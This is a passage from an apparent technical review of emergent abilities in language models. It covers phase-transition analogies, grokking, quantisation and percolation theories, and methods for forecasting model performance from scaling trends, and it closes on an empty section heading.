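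Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel analysed learning in a two-layer network that groks modular addition. As Hong and Hong describe it, the theory gives the network two competing states, one that memorises and one that follows the rule. As regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay) or training time increases, the second state comes to dominate and the order parameter jumps, which makes this a first-order transition. In simulations, the researchers also found mixtures of the two states and a dependence on the network's history.

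The jump is possible because tiny advantages add up. In many models from statistical physics, the odds in favour of one state over another are exp(*Nδ*), where *N* is the number of units and *δ* is the advantage per unit. With an advantage of 0.01 per unit, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 for 100 units and 22,000 to 1 for 1,000. The larger the system, the more abruptly it changes state as *δ* passes through zero.

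Zhao describes a solvable case that uses a simplified form of attention. Each prompt contains examples of an output that is a weighted sum of *d* inputs, and the network must work out the weights from those examples. In the limit, the number of inputs, the length of the prompt and the number of distinct training tasks all grow in fixed proportion, while the number of training prompts grows as *d*². The network memorises the tasks it has seen when there are few tasks per input, but can solve new tasks from the prompt when there are many. The ratio of tasks to inputs is the control parameter, and the error on new tasks can serve as the order parameter.

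These theories cover random labels, modular sums and weighted sums. Nobody has derived a comparable threshold for a full transformer trained on ordinary text.

### Changes that the average loss conceals

Hong and Hong looked for a transition in a network with 3.6 million parameters, far smaller than those on Wei and colleagues' graphs, that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it from five random starts and sampled 30,000 characters at each of many points in training. Between points 230 and 250 of a 600-point run, several measures changed together, while the loss stayed smooth. The average length of correctly spelt words began to rise from about 1.5 characters, later reaching about 2.5. The variety of misspelt words peaked and then fell sharply. The model began to write "you" where it had written "y" or "yo".

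Hong and Hong argue that an artefact of one metric could not produce simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, but the measures are less independent than this suggests. One is the index of dispersion, which is the variance of a count divided by its average and is close to 1 for rare, independent events. Hong and Hong divided the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. During training, the index fell below 1 for correct words and rose towards 1 for incorrect ones, which they took as a sign that correct words had become more orderly.

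Simple counting produces the same pattern. If each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the index is 1 − *p* for correct words and *p* for incorrect ones. When *p* rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the first index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Much of the reversal would therefore occur even in text with no order among its words, as long as more of them were correct. The paper's other main statistic, which measures how far the counts are from those of rare random events, has the same problem.

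The sampling method could also have made the change look sharper. By default the model wrote the most likely character each time, so a rise in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 could change the output completely. Hong and Hong compare the peak in misspellings to crossing a barrier in a first-order transition, but it may have occurred simply because the model started to write longer words, which can be misspelled in many more ways. They tested only one model size and left finite-size scaling to future work, so their data do not fully support the paper's title.

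Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) broke the loss down by individual example. Their method, POLCA, finds a small number of directions in which the network's parameters mainly move during training, calculates how movement in each direction changes the loss on each example, and groups examples whose losses change similarly. Barez and colleagues report that the groups corresponded to concepts that the network learned abruptly, at points where the average loss did not change unusually.

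As with three-digit addition, an abrupt gain on a few tokens barely changes the average loss. Thousands of such gains at different times would add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth scaling law is no evidence that a network learns each thing smoothly. But a method that groups examples by how they change is likely to find groups that change together, so the groups' match with recognisable concepts is the more convincing part of the result. A sudden fall in the loss on one group also doesn't show what changed inside the network.

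### The local learning coefficient

Researchers need to understand the mechanism a network ends up learning before they can define progress measures for grokking. They have also proposed a more general quantity, the local learning coefficient, that can be used without this knowledge. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many parameter settings produce the same function.

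The coefficient describes how quickly the set of good parameters shrinks as one demands a lower loss. Take a model with a single parameter *x* and a loss of *x*². The loss is below 0.01 for *x* between −0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 shrinks that range tenfold. If the loss is *x*⁴ instead, the same change shrinks the range only from ±0.32 to ±0.1. In general, the volume of parameters whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly as

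*ε*^*λ*,

where *λ* is the local learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for *x*² and 1/4 for *x*⁴. A lower value means that the solution tolerates more variation in its parameters, and in this sense the solution is simpler.

In Watanabe's theory, a Bayesian learner with *n* examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of roughly

*nL* + *λ* ln *n*,

where *L* is the loss per example. Compare a simple solution with a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10 to a complex one with a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. The simple solution wins with little data, because the complex one's small advantage in loss doesn't make up for its higher coefficient. The balance tips at about 43,000 examples. Within roughly 500 examples around that point, the odds go from nine to one for the simple solution to nine to one for the complex one. A change in the coefficient can therefore mark a phase transition,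 with the amount of data as the control parameter.

This result concerns a Bayesian learner that weighs all possible parameter values for each amount of data. Gradient descent follows a single path through them, and the theory doesn't guarantee that it will switch at the same point, or at all. The definition also assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which often isn't true in the middle of training.

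Researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling parameters near the current ones and measuring how much the loss rises. Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tracked the estimate throughout transformer training and found that it changed when recognisable structures formed. Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated it for individual attention heads in a two-layer model. Heads with the same function followed similar curves, so the method could sort them by function without a test for induction heads.

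The method can detect a change before anyone has explained it, which is an advantage over a task-specific progress measure. The coefficient is less informative than magnetisation, because two different mechanisms could have the same value. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have so far matched changes in the coefficient to events they already knew about, and that the estimates for individual heads take a lot of computation and have been tried only on toy models.

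### Training time and model size

Krakauer and colleagues object that physicists usually vary one quantity, such as temperature, whereas "scale" combines many. A larger model may have more parameters and be trained on more data and different data. The words in a training text also depend on one another, as do the parameters that change during training. Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that language models have distinct phases, and they again demand evidence from inside the network.

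A jump can depend on several control parameters and still be a phase transition. Water has at least two, temperature and pressure, and physicists map its phases on a diagram with both. Researchers can also hold the training text and design fixed and vary one quantity, as Du and colleagues partly did. The content of the text is harder to treat as a parameter, because a model can learn different things from two collections of equal size, and no single number captures the difference. The solvable models avoid this problem by using artificial data. The demand for evidence from inside the network is stronger still, though induction heads and grokking meet it.

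A single graph of ability against scale also can't show whether the change gets sharper in larger systems. In the magnet, temperature is the control parameter, and physicists increase the number of atoms to see whether the curve sharpens. The usual graph for language models already has size on the horizontal axis, in place of temperature. To test for sharpening, researchers would need to vary something else, such as the amount of training data, and draw the whole curve again for networks of several sizes.

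Training time is an imperfect control parameter for a different reason. A physicist normally lets the magnet settle at each temperature before measuring it, but a network at a given training step has not settled. Hong and Hong cite a caution from Bahri and colleagues that the term "phase transition" is a metaphor in deep learning, because deep learning operates far from equilibrium.

A change can be sudden during training without being sudden as model size increases. Induction heads appear suddenly during training, yet Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning ended at about the same value in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Comparing only finished models with two or more layers would show no jump.

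Conversely, a jump with size can come from stopping the training of smaller models too early. Suppose a model with one billion parameters needs 800 billion tokens of training before an ability appears, and each doubling of size halves that number. If developers stop training every model at 300 billion tokens, the models with one and two billion parameters lack the ability and the one with four billion has it.

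Two findings point more directly to a phase transition as size changes. In the first, training runs by Rosie Zhao and colleagues fell into two separate groups near a critical size, much as a small physical system near a first-order transition may end up in either phase. In the second, the weights of Guth and Ménard's image network changed in a way that Krakauer and colleagues describe as a shift from an exponential pattern to one with no characteristic scale.

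The table compares the main cases with the magnet.

| Case | Control parameter | Order parameter | Change of organisation | Sharper in larger systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | Temperature | Magnetisation | Atoms share a direction | Yes |
| Perceptron with random labels | Patterns per weight | Chance that it can fit all the labels | Suitable weights stop existing | Yes, by proof |
| Simplified attention | Training tasks per input | Error on new tasks | From memorised tasks to working them out | Yes, in theory |
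| Grokking, two-layer theory | Regularisation or training time | Marks which of the two states dominates | From memorising to the rule | Yes, in theory |
| Grokking, observed | Training time | Strength of the trigonometric mechanism | Yes | Not shown |
| Induction heads | Training time | Attention to the position that the pattern predicts | Yes | Not shown; too few snapshots of large models |
| Syntax acquisition | Training time | Attention that follows grammar | Yes | Not shown |
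| Character-level model | Training time | Statistics of its text | Not examined | Not tested; one size only |
| Groups of examples (POLCA) | Training time | Loss on each group | Not shown by the loss alone | Not shown |
| Test scores against scale | Scale, which combines several quantities | None inside the network | Seldom examined | Cannot be tested on one such graph |

Researchers could fill most of the gaps in the last column without a very large model. Olsson and colleagues saved their small transformers every 50 steps, often enough to measure how long induction heads took to form. Repeating those runs at increasing widths, with several random starts for each, would show whether induction heads form over a smaller share of training as the network gets wider.

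## Theories of why abilities appear at a threshold

Researchers have proposed several theories to explain why some abilities appear within a narrow range of model size or training time even though the model's average loss falls smoothly. The theories make different assumptions about what an ability consists of, so they attribute its appearance to different causes: more parameters, more examples, the acquisition of simpler skills, or more connections between things already encountered in training.

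### The smallest logic circuit for a task

In a 2025 post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, Wayne Joubert considers the task of adding 1 to an 8-bit number (with 255 going back to 0). Someone could list all possible logic circuits in order of size and try each until one worked. That circuit would have some number of gates, *K*, and no circuit with fewer gates could solve the task exactly.

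If the gates are NAND gates, *K* is at most 35. The last digit always flips, which takes one gate. Each of the next six columns uses a half adder, which takes five gates. The top column uses only an XOR, which takes four, because its carry is unused.

A language model also has a limited number of parameters, and training spreads them over a huge number of tasks. Joubert suggests that as models get larger, the share available for a given task eventually becomes big enough to hold an exact method, and the ability then seems to appear suddenly. He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof.

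The premise holds because every task with finitely many inputs has a smallest logic circuit. But performance need not jump at *K*. For example, a circuit that handles only the lowest few digits and copies the rest unchanged is wrong only when a carry should have gone beyond those digits.

| Digits handled | NAND gates | Share of the 256 numbers it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 75% |
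| 4 | 15 | 93.8% |
| 6 | 25 | 98.4% |
| 7 | 30 | 99.2% |
| 8 | 35 | 100% |

Accuracy improves from the first gate onwards, and the last few gates add the least. Joubert anticipates this kind of objection and replies that someone who needs every byte to be right gets no partial credit. The threshold then comes from the standard of success, as it does with exact-match scoring. The same is true of his comparison with curve fitting. A polynomial needs *N* coefficients to pass exactly through *N* arbitrary points. Joubert says that accuracy jumps to infinity when the fit becomes exact, but he treats accuracy as the reciprocal of the error. If the points are pure noise, each added coefficient removes the same amount of squared error on average, and the error reaches zero without a jump.

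The argument also depends on training finding something close to the smallest logic circuit. Joubert concedes that language models seem to do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics, and that adding heuristics one by one would raise scores more gradually. He adds that a switch from heuristics to an exact method might still look abrupt. Nikankin and colleagues saw no such switch in the Pythia training checkpoints they examined.

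### A queue of skills

If many tasks share one budget, something must decide which of them a network learns first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that it learns the most useful ones first, and that usefulness depends mainly on how often a skill is needed. Their theory makes three assumptions:

1. Predicting text breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and a network either has each one or lacks it. Michaud and colleagues call these quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy.
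2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in that order.
3. The frequencies of use follow a power law. The share of examples that need the *k*th quantum is proportional to *k*^−(*α* + 1), where *α* is a positive number.

A network that has learned the first *n* quanta still does badly on examples that need a later one. If each missing quantum adds the same amount to the loss on those examples, the excess loss is proportional to the sum of *k*^−(*α* + 1) over all *k* above *n*. Replacing the sum with an integral gives approximately

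*n*^−*α* / *α*,

which is a smooth power law in *n*. Michaud and colleagues also tried other assumptions about how much each quantum reduces the loss, and got power laws again, sometimes with a small logarithmic correction.

If *α* = 0.4, the first 10 quanta leave 31 per cent of the excess loss, the first 100 leave 13 per cent, and the first 1,000 leave 5 per cent. When the network learns the 101st quantum, loss on the examples that need that skill falls to its minimum. But only about one example in 2,000 needs it, so the drop is too small to see in the average loss.

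If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with *N* parameters can hold a number of quanta proportional to *N*, and the excess loss falls as *N*^−*α*. If learning each quantum requires the same number of examples that use it, a network trained on *D* examples can learn a number of quanta proportional to *D*^(1/(*α* + 1)), and the excess loss falls as *D*^−(*α*/(*α* + 1)). With *α* = 0.4, the exponents are 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data.

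### Five hundred hidden parities

Michaud and colleagues tested this on a larger version of the hidden-parity problem, which they call multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Only one control bit is on, and it indicates which of 500 subtasks to solve. Each subtask is to compute the parity of its own three task bits, and the network has to learn which three from labelled examples.

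The researchers made the subtask frequencies follow a power law with *α* = 0.4. The most common subtask then accounts for about 35 per cent of examples and the rarest for about one in 17,000, so a training batch of 20,000 examples contains about 6,900 of the most common and typically one of the rarest. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The researchers trained some on fresh examples at every step and others repeatedly on a fixed set of between 10,000 and 5 million examples.

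The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues later analysed a simplified model of the same task in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024). In their model, each parity again has its own sharp transition, whether one varies the number of parameters, the amount of data or the number of training steps.

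The measured exponents matched the theory less well. For training steps, the exponent was about 0.45, while the theory predicted 0.29. A subtask ten times rarer took only about six and a half times as long to learn, whereas the theory had assumed it would take ten times as long. For model size, the exponent was a little lower than predicted when *α* was small and higher when *α* was large.

A more basic limit of the test is that the researchers built the separate subtasks and the power law into the data. The experiment therefore shows that sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve when the data have that structure, but not whether ordinary text has it.

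### Looking for quanta in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues therefore studied the Pythia language models, which have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. They recorded each model's loss on each of about 10 million tokens. The average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083 for all but the largest model.

On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind monogenic and the second polygenic, after the terms in genetics for traits that depend on one gene or on many. A monogenic token, whose loss drops once, would depend on a single quantum, and a polygenic token, whose loss declines gradually, would depend on many.

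The same idea can explain why some BIG-Bench tasks jump and others improve steadily. A task would jump if the quanta it needs are close together in the queue, and improve steadily if they are spread out. But one quantum can explain a sharp curve and many can explain a smooth one, so no curve contradicts the theory unless someone can identify the quanta independently. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise.

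They did try to identify quanta independently. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently, they calculated how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then grouped the tokens with similar patterns. They reasoned that predictions that rely on the same mechanism should depend on the same parameters. Many of the groups made sense, such as one in which the model was continuing a numbered sequence.

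If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08, to match the scaling of the loss. The measured slope was −1.24, but this agreement is encouraging at best, because Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they tried the method on the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. With an uncertainty of 0.2, the slope could be anywhere from −1.04 to −1.44, which means an *α* between 0.04 and 0.44. A tenfold increase in parameters would then remove between 9 and 64 per cent of the excess loss.

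### Skills that need other skills

In the 2023 model, the quanta are independent and only their frequency decides the order. A follow-up by Michaud and colleagues, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), describes this as one of the model's main limitations, since people usually have to learn simple things before complicated ones. Michaud and colleagues changed the parity task so that two or more control bits can be on at once. If two are on, the answer is the parity of both sets of hidden bits together, six bits in all. Among 100 bits there are 161,700 possible triples and about 1.2 billion possible sets of six, but a network that has already learned both triples only needs to combine two answers.

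An experiment in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) shows that networks can use skills they have already learned to learn a harder one. A network received 32 bits and had to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, of bits 3 and 4, and of all four. It began to learn the four-bit parity right after it had become perfect at the other two. When the researchers replaced that task with the parity of four unrelated bits, which is equally hard for a network starting from nothing, the network learned it much later.

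In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), losses on individual tasks fall at different times and their weighted total looks smooth, even though each task depends on intermediate results. Each task is a tree of small parities joined by NAND gates, and the network is given neither the tree nor any intermediate result. Joining the parities by XOR would not have worked, because a parity of parities is just a longer parity, which the network could compute without following the tree.

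A task's dependence on several skills could also explain why performance rises late and steeply. Suppose a task needs three skills, each of which works 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time in five successively larger models. If failures are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.1, 3, 12.5, 34 and 73 per cent of the time. Each skill improves by 20 percentage points at every step, but more than half of the task's improvement comes at the last step. Exact-match scores jump because of the same multiplication, applied to tokens instead of skills.

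In *Compositional abilities emerge multiplicatively*, Okawa and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in diffusion models, which generate images. Using simple pictures that varied in shape, colour and size, they tested whether the models could produce combinations missing from the training data. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) summarise the argument that a model cannot do well on the combination until it has every ability involved, and that its performance then grows suddenly.

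In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) take the measured scaling laws as given and argue that competence at combinations of several basic skills emerges at nearly the same scale as competence at the basic skills themselves.

The two claims are compatible. If each skill fails 10 per cent of the time, a pair of skills fails 19 per cent of the time. If the failure rate of each skill is halved, the pair fails just under 10 per cent of the time, about as often as a single skill did before. After another halving, groups of four reach the same level. Combinations do come later, but each doubling in the number of skills requires only one more halving of the error.

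Arora and Goyal call this "slingshot generalization" because it seems to exceed what a model could learn from its training data. With 1,000 basic skills there are about 8 trillion possible groups of five, and no body of training text could illustrate them all. The analysis starts from the scaling laws and avoids the details of training, which Arora and Goyal consider too difficult to analyse mathematically. It therefore cannot explain how a network comes to combine skills, or why the loss falls as it does.

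Networks do not always learn the parts of a task in the order a person would expect. In an experiment in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers were trained to add, writing the last digit of each answer first. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit of every answer in the training data with a random one, the networks failed to learn any of the lower digits, even though the method taught in school finds those digits without using the thousands digit.

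A likely reason is that the leading digit is easier to start on. A large number anywhere in the sum suggests that the leading digit is high. The last digit resembles a parity, since someone who knows the last digits of all but one of the numbers still has to guess the last digit of the sum. The networks may have been using the higher digits to help reach the lower ones.

The same paper found that networks can learn several parts of a task in parallel. Sorting whole numbers, for example, involves comparing their lengths first, then comparing digits only if the lengths are equal. When networks learned such rules together, the rules could interfere with each other, which may make the networks less accurate on inputs unlike those in training.

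### Clusters in a random graph

Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics and physics, studies the point at which scattered connections join up. In a simple example, links are added between randomly chosen pairs from a million dots, and dots connected by a chain of links form a cluster. While the dots average fewer than one link each, even the largest cluster contains only a tiny share of them. Once the average exceeds one, a single giant cluster forms. It contains about 18 per cent of the dots at an average of 1.1 links, and about 80 per cent at an average of 2.

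To see why the critical value is one, start at any dot and follow its links outwards. If each dot leads on average to fewer than one new dot, the chain dies out. If it leads to more than one, the chain can go on growing. The size of the giant cluster follows from a similar argument. Let *S* be the share of dots in it and *c* the average number of links. A dot stays outside only if none of its links leads into the cluster, and the chance of that is exp(−*cS*). So

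*S* = 1 − exp(−*cS*),

and solving this for *c* = 1.1 and *c* = 2 gives the two percentages.

Adding 100,000 links among the million dots raises the average from 0.9 links per dot to 1.1, and the largest cluster grows from well under 1 per cent of the dots to 18 per cent. This is a phase transition in the physicists' sense. The average number of links is the control parameter, the share of dots in the largest cluster is the order parameter, and the change gets sharper as the number of dots increases.

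*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as the dots. A model can do a task that combines several skills only if all of them belong to the giant cluster. For a task with five skills, the chance is *S*⁵, which is 0.02 per cent at an average of 1.1 links per skill, 7 per cent at 1.5, 32 per cent at 2 and 74 per cent at 3. Percolation and the need for several skills therefore reinforce each other. The paper also arranges skills in levels, with lower skills as prerequisites for higher ones. Scores rise more smoothly on a test that draws on several levels, because they average over the levels' separate transitions.

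### Concepts as clusters

Lubana and colleagues applied percolation to the content of the training data and tested the idea on trained networks. They invented a language with an English-like grammar and rules about which words go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The main version had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes such as humans. The data included only 15 per cent of the valid entity-property pairs within a class. A small GPT-style model learned to write sentences, unscramble them, and build them from given words. It saw new sentences at every step, so its learning was not a case of grokking.

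The model learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its performance on which subjects, verbs and objects go together rose from almost zero to perfect, and the loss dropped suddenly. Its scores on unscrambling and on building sentences rose shortly afterwards. The share of sentences in which the description suited the entity stayed slightly above 10 per cent, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, until about 10,000 steps, then climbed to 30 to 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues calculate that memorised pairings could account for 15 per cent, or 20 at most, so the model must have inferred pairings it had never seen.

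The percolation model explains how a neural network might infer pairings that are absent from its training data. It links an entity to a property whenever the data pair them. If the data pair "man" with "walk", "man" with "stoic", and "lawyer" with "walk", a chain of links runs from "lawyer" through "walk" and "man" to "stoic", and the network can infer that a lawyer may be stoic. If "telephone" is linked only to "ring", no chain connects it to the others. A concept such as "human" corresponds to a cluster of entities and properties, and the network can generalise across the concept once links connect the whole cluster.

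Here the dots are of two kinds, entities and properties, and the threshold number of links is the square root of the product of their numbers. For one class, with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is about 400 links. At that point each entity has about 4.5 properties on average, and each property leads to about 0.22 other entities, so each entity leads to about one new entity.

If this is right, quadrupling the number of properties while keeping the number of entities the same should double the training the model needs before it starts to generalise. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties and found that the rise in correct descriptions shifted as predicted. Learning the grammar took the same time in every version, also as predicted.

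Unscrambling descriptive sentences didn't follow the rule. The training the model needed before it could do this grew with the number of properties to the power of 1.5, so four times as many properties meant eight times as much training. With twice as many entities, the exponent was close to 2. Lubana and colleagues can't yet explain this, but they suspect an interaction with other things the model has to learn for that task.

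The theory also predicts how the threshold moves better than it predicts where the threshold lies. The training data contained up to 24,300 different pairings per class, about 60 times the number needed. Converting links into training steps requires knowing how many times a network must see a pairing before it counts as a link, which the theory does not specify.

Percolation does not imply a dramatic jump in this case either. Because there are far more properties than entities, most properties have no links at the threshold. A chain connects about a third of all pairs at twice the threshold and about three fifths at four times the threshold, by the same kind of calculation as for the simple graph. The curve bends upwards and then climbs gradually, much like the one Lubana and colleagues measured.

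Lubana and colleagues draw on this work to define an ability as emergent if performance on it improves nonlinearly, several tasks improve at the same time, and the network at that point learns a structure underlying the data that the ability depends on. The last condition is close to what Krakauer and colleagues demand, but Lubana and colleagues can check it from outside the network, by scoring grammar and word pairings, because they designed the language. For natural language, someone would first have to work out what the structures are.

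Percolation may also explain the power law that the quantisation model takes for granted in the third assumption of Michaud and colleagues. Near the threshold, a random graph has clusters whose sizes follow a power law, and the assumed power law would result if data really have this structure. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* uses percolation to unite the idea of separate subtasks with another explanation of scaling laws, in which a network fits a smooth function more and more finely.

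### Where the theories disagree

All of these theories allow the average to change smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly, so observing both does not favour any of them. They differ in what they predict would make an ability appear earlier.

| Theory | What should bring the ability forward | What should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest logic circuit | More parameters, or fewer tasks competing for them | More examples, once the network has enough |
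| Quantisation, with independent skills | More examples that need the skill | Training on related skills |
| Combination of skills | Training on the component skills | More of a component that already works reliably |
| Percolation | New pairings of familiar things | Repeats of pairings the model already knows |

Several experiments on language models bear on these predictions, though most had other aims. A limited budget that goes to the most common material first would produce both thresholds that Gu and colleagues (2025) found, one in model size and one in the share of biographies in the training text. Size alone cannot explain when abilities appear, because the smaller models that Du and colleagues trained for longer did as well as larger ones with the same loss.

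Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found groups of examples that models learn abruptly, which fits the first assumption of the quantisation model. This finding does not test the other two assumptions, which concern the order of learning and the power law.

The evidence on combining skills is mixed. In the parity experiments, having the component skills was nearly enough for success. But the GPT-3 models that Press and colleagues tested in 2022 often failed questions that required two facts, even when they could recall each fact separately. If the success rate were just the product of the success rates on the two parts, a model that could recall both facts would almost always succeed. Combining facts in a single pass seems to be a further skill that this product doesn't include.

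Averaging can also produce a flat stretch. Berti and colleagues describe work on questions of varying difficulty in which scores on some rise and then fall with scale, while scores on others fall and then rise. Suppose that in four successive models the easy questions score 30, 40, 35 and 60 per cent, and the hard ones 30, 20, 25 and 40. The average is 30, 30, 30 and 50, which looks like a threshold even though the scores on both groups were changing throughout. None of the theories in the table predicts that a larger model will do worse.

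These theories also leave out chance. In experiments by Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2026), two runs near the critical size that differed only in their random choices could end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

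## Predicting abilities before a larger model is trained

A developer and the authorities would like to know before training starts whether the next language model will be able to find and exploit flaws in software. They need a forecast based on existing models, but it doesn't have to explain the ability or settle whether the ability will appear suddenly.

A sudden change can be predictable. One BIG-Bench task that Wei and colleagues listed as emergent asks a model to unscramble the letters of a word. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used weaker models that did badly on this task to predict the steep rise in stronger models' performance.

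Forecasters can also fail to predict gradual improvement. In 2021 Steinhardt ran a forecasting competition on future test scores, and CSET reports that participants greatly underestimated some of the results for 2022. They expected a score of about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and Google's Minerva reached 50. Minerva's scores rose gradually with model size, from 25 per cent with 8 billion parameters to 43 with 62 billion and 50 with 540 billion. The forecasters had not anticipated changes in method. Google had trained the models further on mathematical text, had them write out their steps, and taken the most common answer from many attempts at each problem.

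According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the mirage paper had "debunked" the work of Wei and colleagues. The committee confused whether abilities improve smoothly with whether they can be predicted. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smoother metrics after others had reported the jumps, so their curves alone don't show that anyone could have predicted the abilities before the larger models were trained.

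### Extrapolating the loss and the score

The loss is the easiest thing to forecast. OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Developers can't tell from the loss alone what a model will be able to do, so they add a second stage. For Llama 3, Meta first estimated how the loss on the correct answers to a test would fall with computation, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to the share of questions answered correctly.

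Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors from the two stages compound. They went straight from computation to accuracy with the formula

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*,

where *Q* is the accuracy, *C* is the training computation, and *A* and *α* are positive numbers fitted separately for each test. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose *α* is 0.3 and some model scores 20 per cent:

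| Computation, relative to that model | −ln *Q* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 6.4 | 0.2% |
| 1/10 | 3.2 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% |

The middle column halves at every step, while accuracy barely changes at first and then climbs. Someone who could measure the first two rows precisely could predict the remaining rows.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller training runs and used it to predict the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Over 12 tests, the average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. They left out every run that scored less than five points above chance because such scores were too noisy to fit, so the method works only once models have begun to succeed at a task.

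OpenAI had forecast further ahead with GPT-4, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computation. It predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that software marks as passed or failed. Models with the same average can differ widely in how often they succeed. A model that always solves one problem and solves another 1 per cent of the time has the same average logarithm as a model that solves both 10 per cent of the time, but the first succeeds about five times as often.

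### How often the trend holds

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Scores closely followed a simple function of the loss on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

The 39 per cent may understate the share of abilities that can be predicted. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation, so they counted a steep S-curve as a failure even if another method could have forecast it. More troubling, they found that trends could change with the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one research group's models and an irregular one in another's, although both groups had used some of the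 same training text. The groups differed in details such as the number of answer options. On one test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which of two training collections seemed to give better results at a given loss.

These results are compatible with the small errors in Krajewski and colleagues' forecast, which held the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed and changed little except scale. A developer moving to a new generation of models usually changes the data and training method too, so a curve fitted to the old recipe may not apply to the new one.

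To predict scores on multiple-choice tests, a forecaster also has to predict how much probability a model will give each wrong answer, a difficulty that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 0.5, it answers wrongly. Even a perfect forecast of the correct option's probability would therefore not be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly.

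The researchers measured how much predictability was lost under different scoring methods, using five families of models and 12 sets of questions. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' training computation and their scores. On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, about 90 per cent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Only 40 per cent did when the researchers divided that probability by the total for all the answer options. Grading each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

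Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift of probability from one wrong answer to another can change the grade on one question without other questions cancelling out the change. The Brier score is continuous but didn't restore the lost correlation either, so a smooth metric isn't enough for a forecast if it also depends on the wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but these probabilities varied by several orders of magnitude even when the right answer had the same probability.

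A newer method tries to get more information from each model. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* gives models worked solutions to read and records how well they predict each token, for example whether the actual next token is among the five they rated most likely. A model that can't solve a problem may still follow someone else's solution, so this measure can rise while the test score stays at chance.

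The researchers applied the new measure to snapshots of one model, OLMo-3-7B, and predicted its accuracy on ten tests about 18 times further into training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for one from computation. However, the new measure was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and on one it missed by 6.9 points where the forecast from computation was almost exact. The forecasts covered only one model trained for longer, and it is unknown whether the measure would work for a larger model or for tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

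The other method, from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), replaces the formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of public models. Its average error on 66 tests was 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-curve. A learned predictor suits the variety of curve shapes that Lourie and colleagues found, but it has no obvious way to predict a kind of curve that was absent from the histories it learned from.

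### Tasks on which every model still fails

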